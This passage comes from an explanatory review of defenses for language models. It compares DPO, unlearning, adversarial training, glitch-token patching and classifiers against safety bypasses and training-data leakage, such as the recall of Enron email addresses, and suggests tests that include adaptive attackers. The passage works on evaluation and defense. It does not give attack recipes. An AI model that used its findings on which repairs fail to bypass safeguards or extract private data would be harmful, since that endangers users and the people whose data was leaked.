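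The study includes one of the few tests of refusal and leakage in the same models. The researchers measured leakage by giving each model the names of people in the Enron emails, a public collection often found in training data, and counting how often it gave the right email address. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a safety repair that trains a model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones, reduced this leakage by 13% to 29% in three models. Poor coverage doesn't explain this well, since training on harmful requests does little to make questions about email addresses more familiar. The hidden-behavior hypothesis fits better, because stronger post-training may hide more of what a model has learned. But an email address is far shorter than 50 tokens, so the result may not extend to long passages.

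Another safety method, unlearning, increased a Mistral model's leakage of email addresses by 60%. The model refused direct questions about private information as often as before, so a test of refusal alone would have missed the increase.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety, so the researchers checked whether a similar amount of other training would have the same effect as NPO. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on math problems for as long as they had trained it with NPO. The math training lowered compliance with harmful instructions by 6%, while NPO had raised it by 35%, so in this case the increase came from the defense itself.

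The order of repairs also matters. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied defenses one after another to six models. They measured what share of the first defense's benefit the next one undid:

share undone = (*R*₂ − *R*₁)/(*R*₀ − *R*₁).

*R*₀ is the risk before either defense, *R*₁ the risk after the first and *R*₂ the risk after both. In the smallest Llama model, DPO lowered the rate of harmful replies from about 65% to 46.7%, and NPO then raised it to 51%, undoing 23% of the improvement. The table gives results for combinations of two safety methods and two unlearning methods across the six models.

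| Order | Cases in which the second step undid some of the benefit | Largest share undone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, then unlearning | 9 of 24 | 70% |
| Unlearning, then safety training | 8 of 24 | 5% |

Unlearning first was clearly safer in these tests, but it isn't always possible, because a request to delete data may arrive long after safety training. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the models had to forget facts they had learned in fine-tuning about invented authors. Unlearning text from pretraining may work differently.

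One of the safety methods was adversarial training, which might increase leakage by fitting a model more closely to its training examples. Meng and colleagues found that it undid at most 5% of the benefit of unlearning and often increased that benefit. They measured how well the model could still predict the forgotten answers, but not whether an attacker could tell which examples it had trained on, so that kind of leakage could still rise.

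Some of the conflicts may be avoidable. In several cases, the second defense reversed changes inside the model that had supported the first. Penalizing such reversals during training reduced the damage in six selected cases, while the second defense still worked.

### Comparing the repairs

The table covers the main repairs in this section and the previous one. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed here measured that outcome.

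| Repair | Safety bypasses | Recitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing glitch tokens (GlitchPatch) | Unsafe replies fell from 23.4% to 6.1% | Untested |
| Patching sink neurons | Untested | Untested, apart from example replies |
| Reading hidden states (MTK) | Caught 95% in one older model | Untested |
| Wider safety data | Worked for a stray space, but not for other punctuation | Untested |
| Refusal beyond the first few tokens | Untested | Untested |
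| Latent adversarial training | Untested; made harmful text less likely | Mixed results on planted strings |
| Preference training for safety (DPO) | Fewer harmful replies | Leaked 13% to 29% fewer email addresses; long passages untested |
| Deduplication | Untested | Reduces it, but misses near-copies |
| Goldfish loss | Untested | Prevented nearly all long recitation, except of famous texts |
| Differential privacy | 17% more compliance in one model | Limits the effect of single examples, but not of many copies |
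| Unlearning | From 16% less compliance to 35% more | Suppresses chosen facts; long passages untested |
| Removal before pretraining | Removes knowledge, but not willingness to comply | Untested |
| Harm classifiers on input and output | Blocked 95% of attempts | Untested |
| Verbatim-match filter | Untested | Blocks exact copies, but misses near-copies |

Only a few of these repairs have results for both failures, and most of those results come from small models or indirect measures. To call a repair adequate for both, a developer should require three things:

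- **New kinds of input.** The test should include whole classes of input that the developer didn't use to build the repair, such as a language or an encoding. New examples of a familiar class are not enough.
- **Both outcomes.** The same model should face harmful requests and attempts to extract training data, before and after the repair. The developer should count useful harmful answers and long matches, and check that the model still answers ordinary requests.
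- **Attackers who adapt.** People who know how the repair works should have time to get around it. If the weights are public, they should also be free to fine-tune the model and remove any filters.

The developer should set the acceptable failure rates in advance, because a small test with no failures can show little. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no recitations, and the result would hold only for the kinds of input tested.
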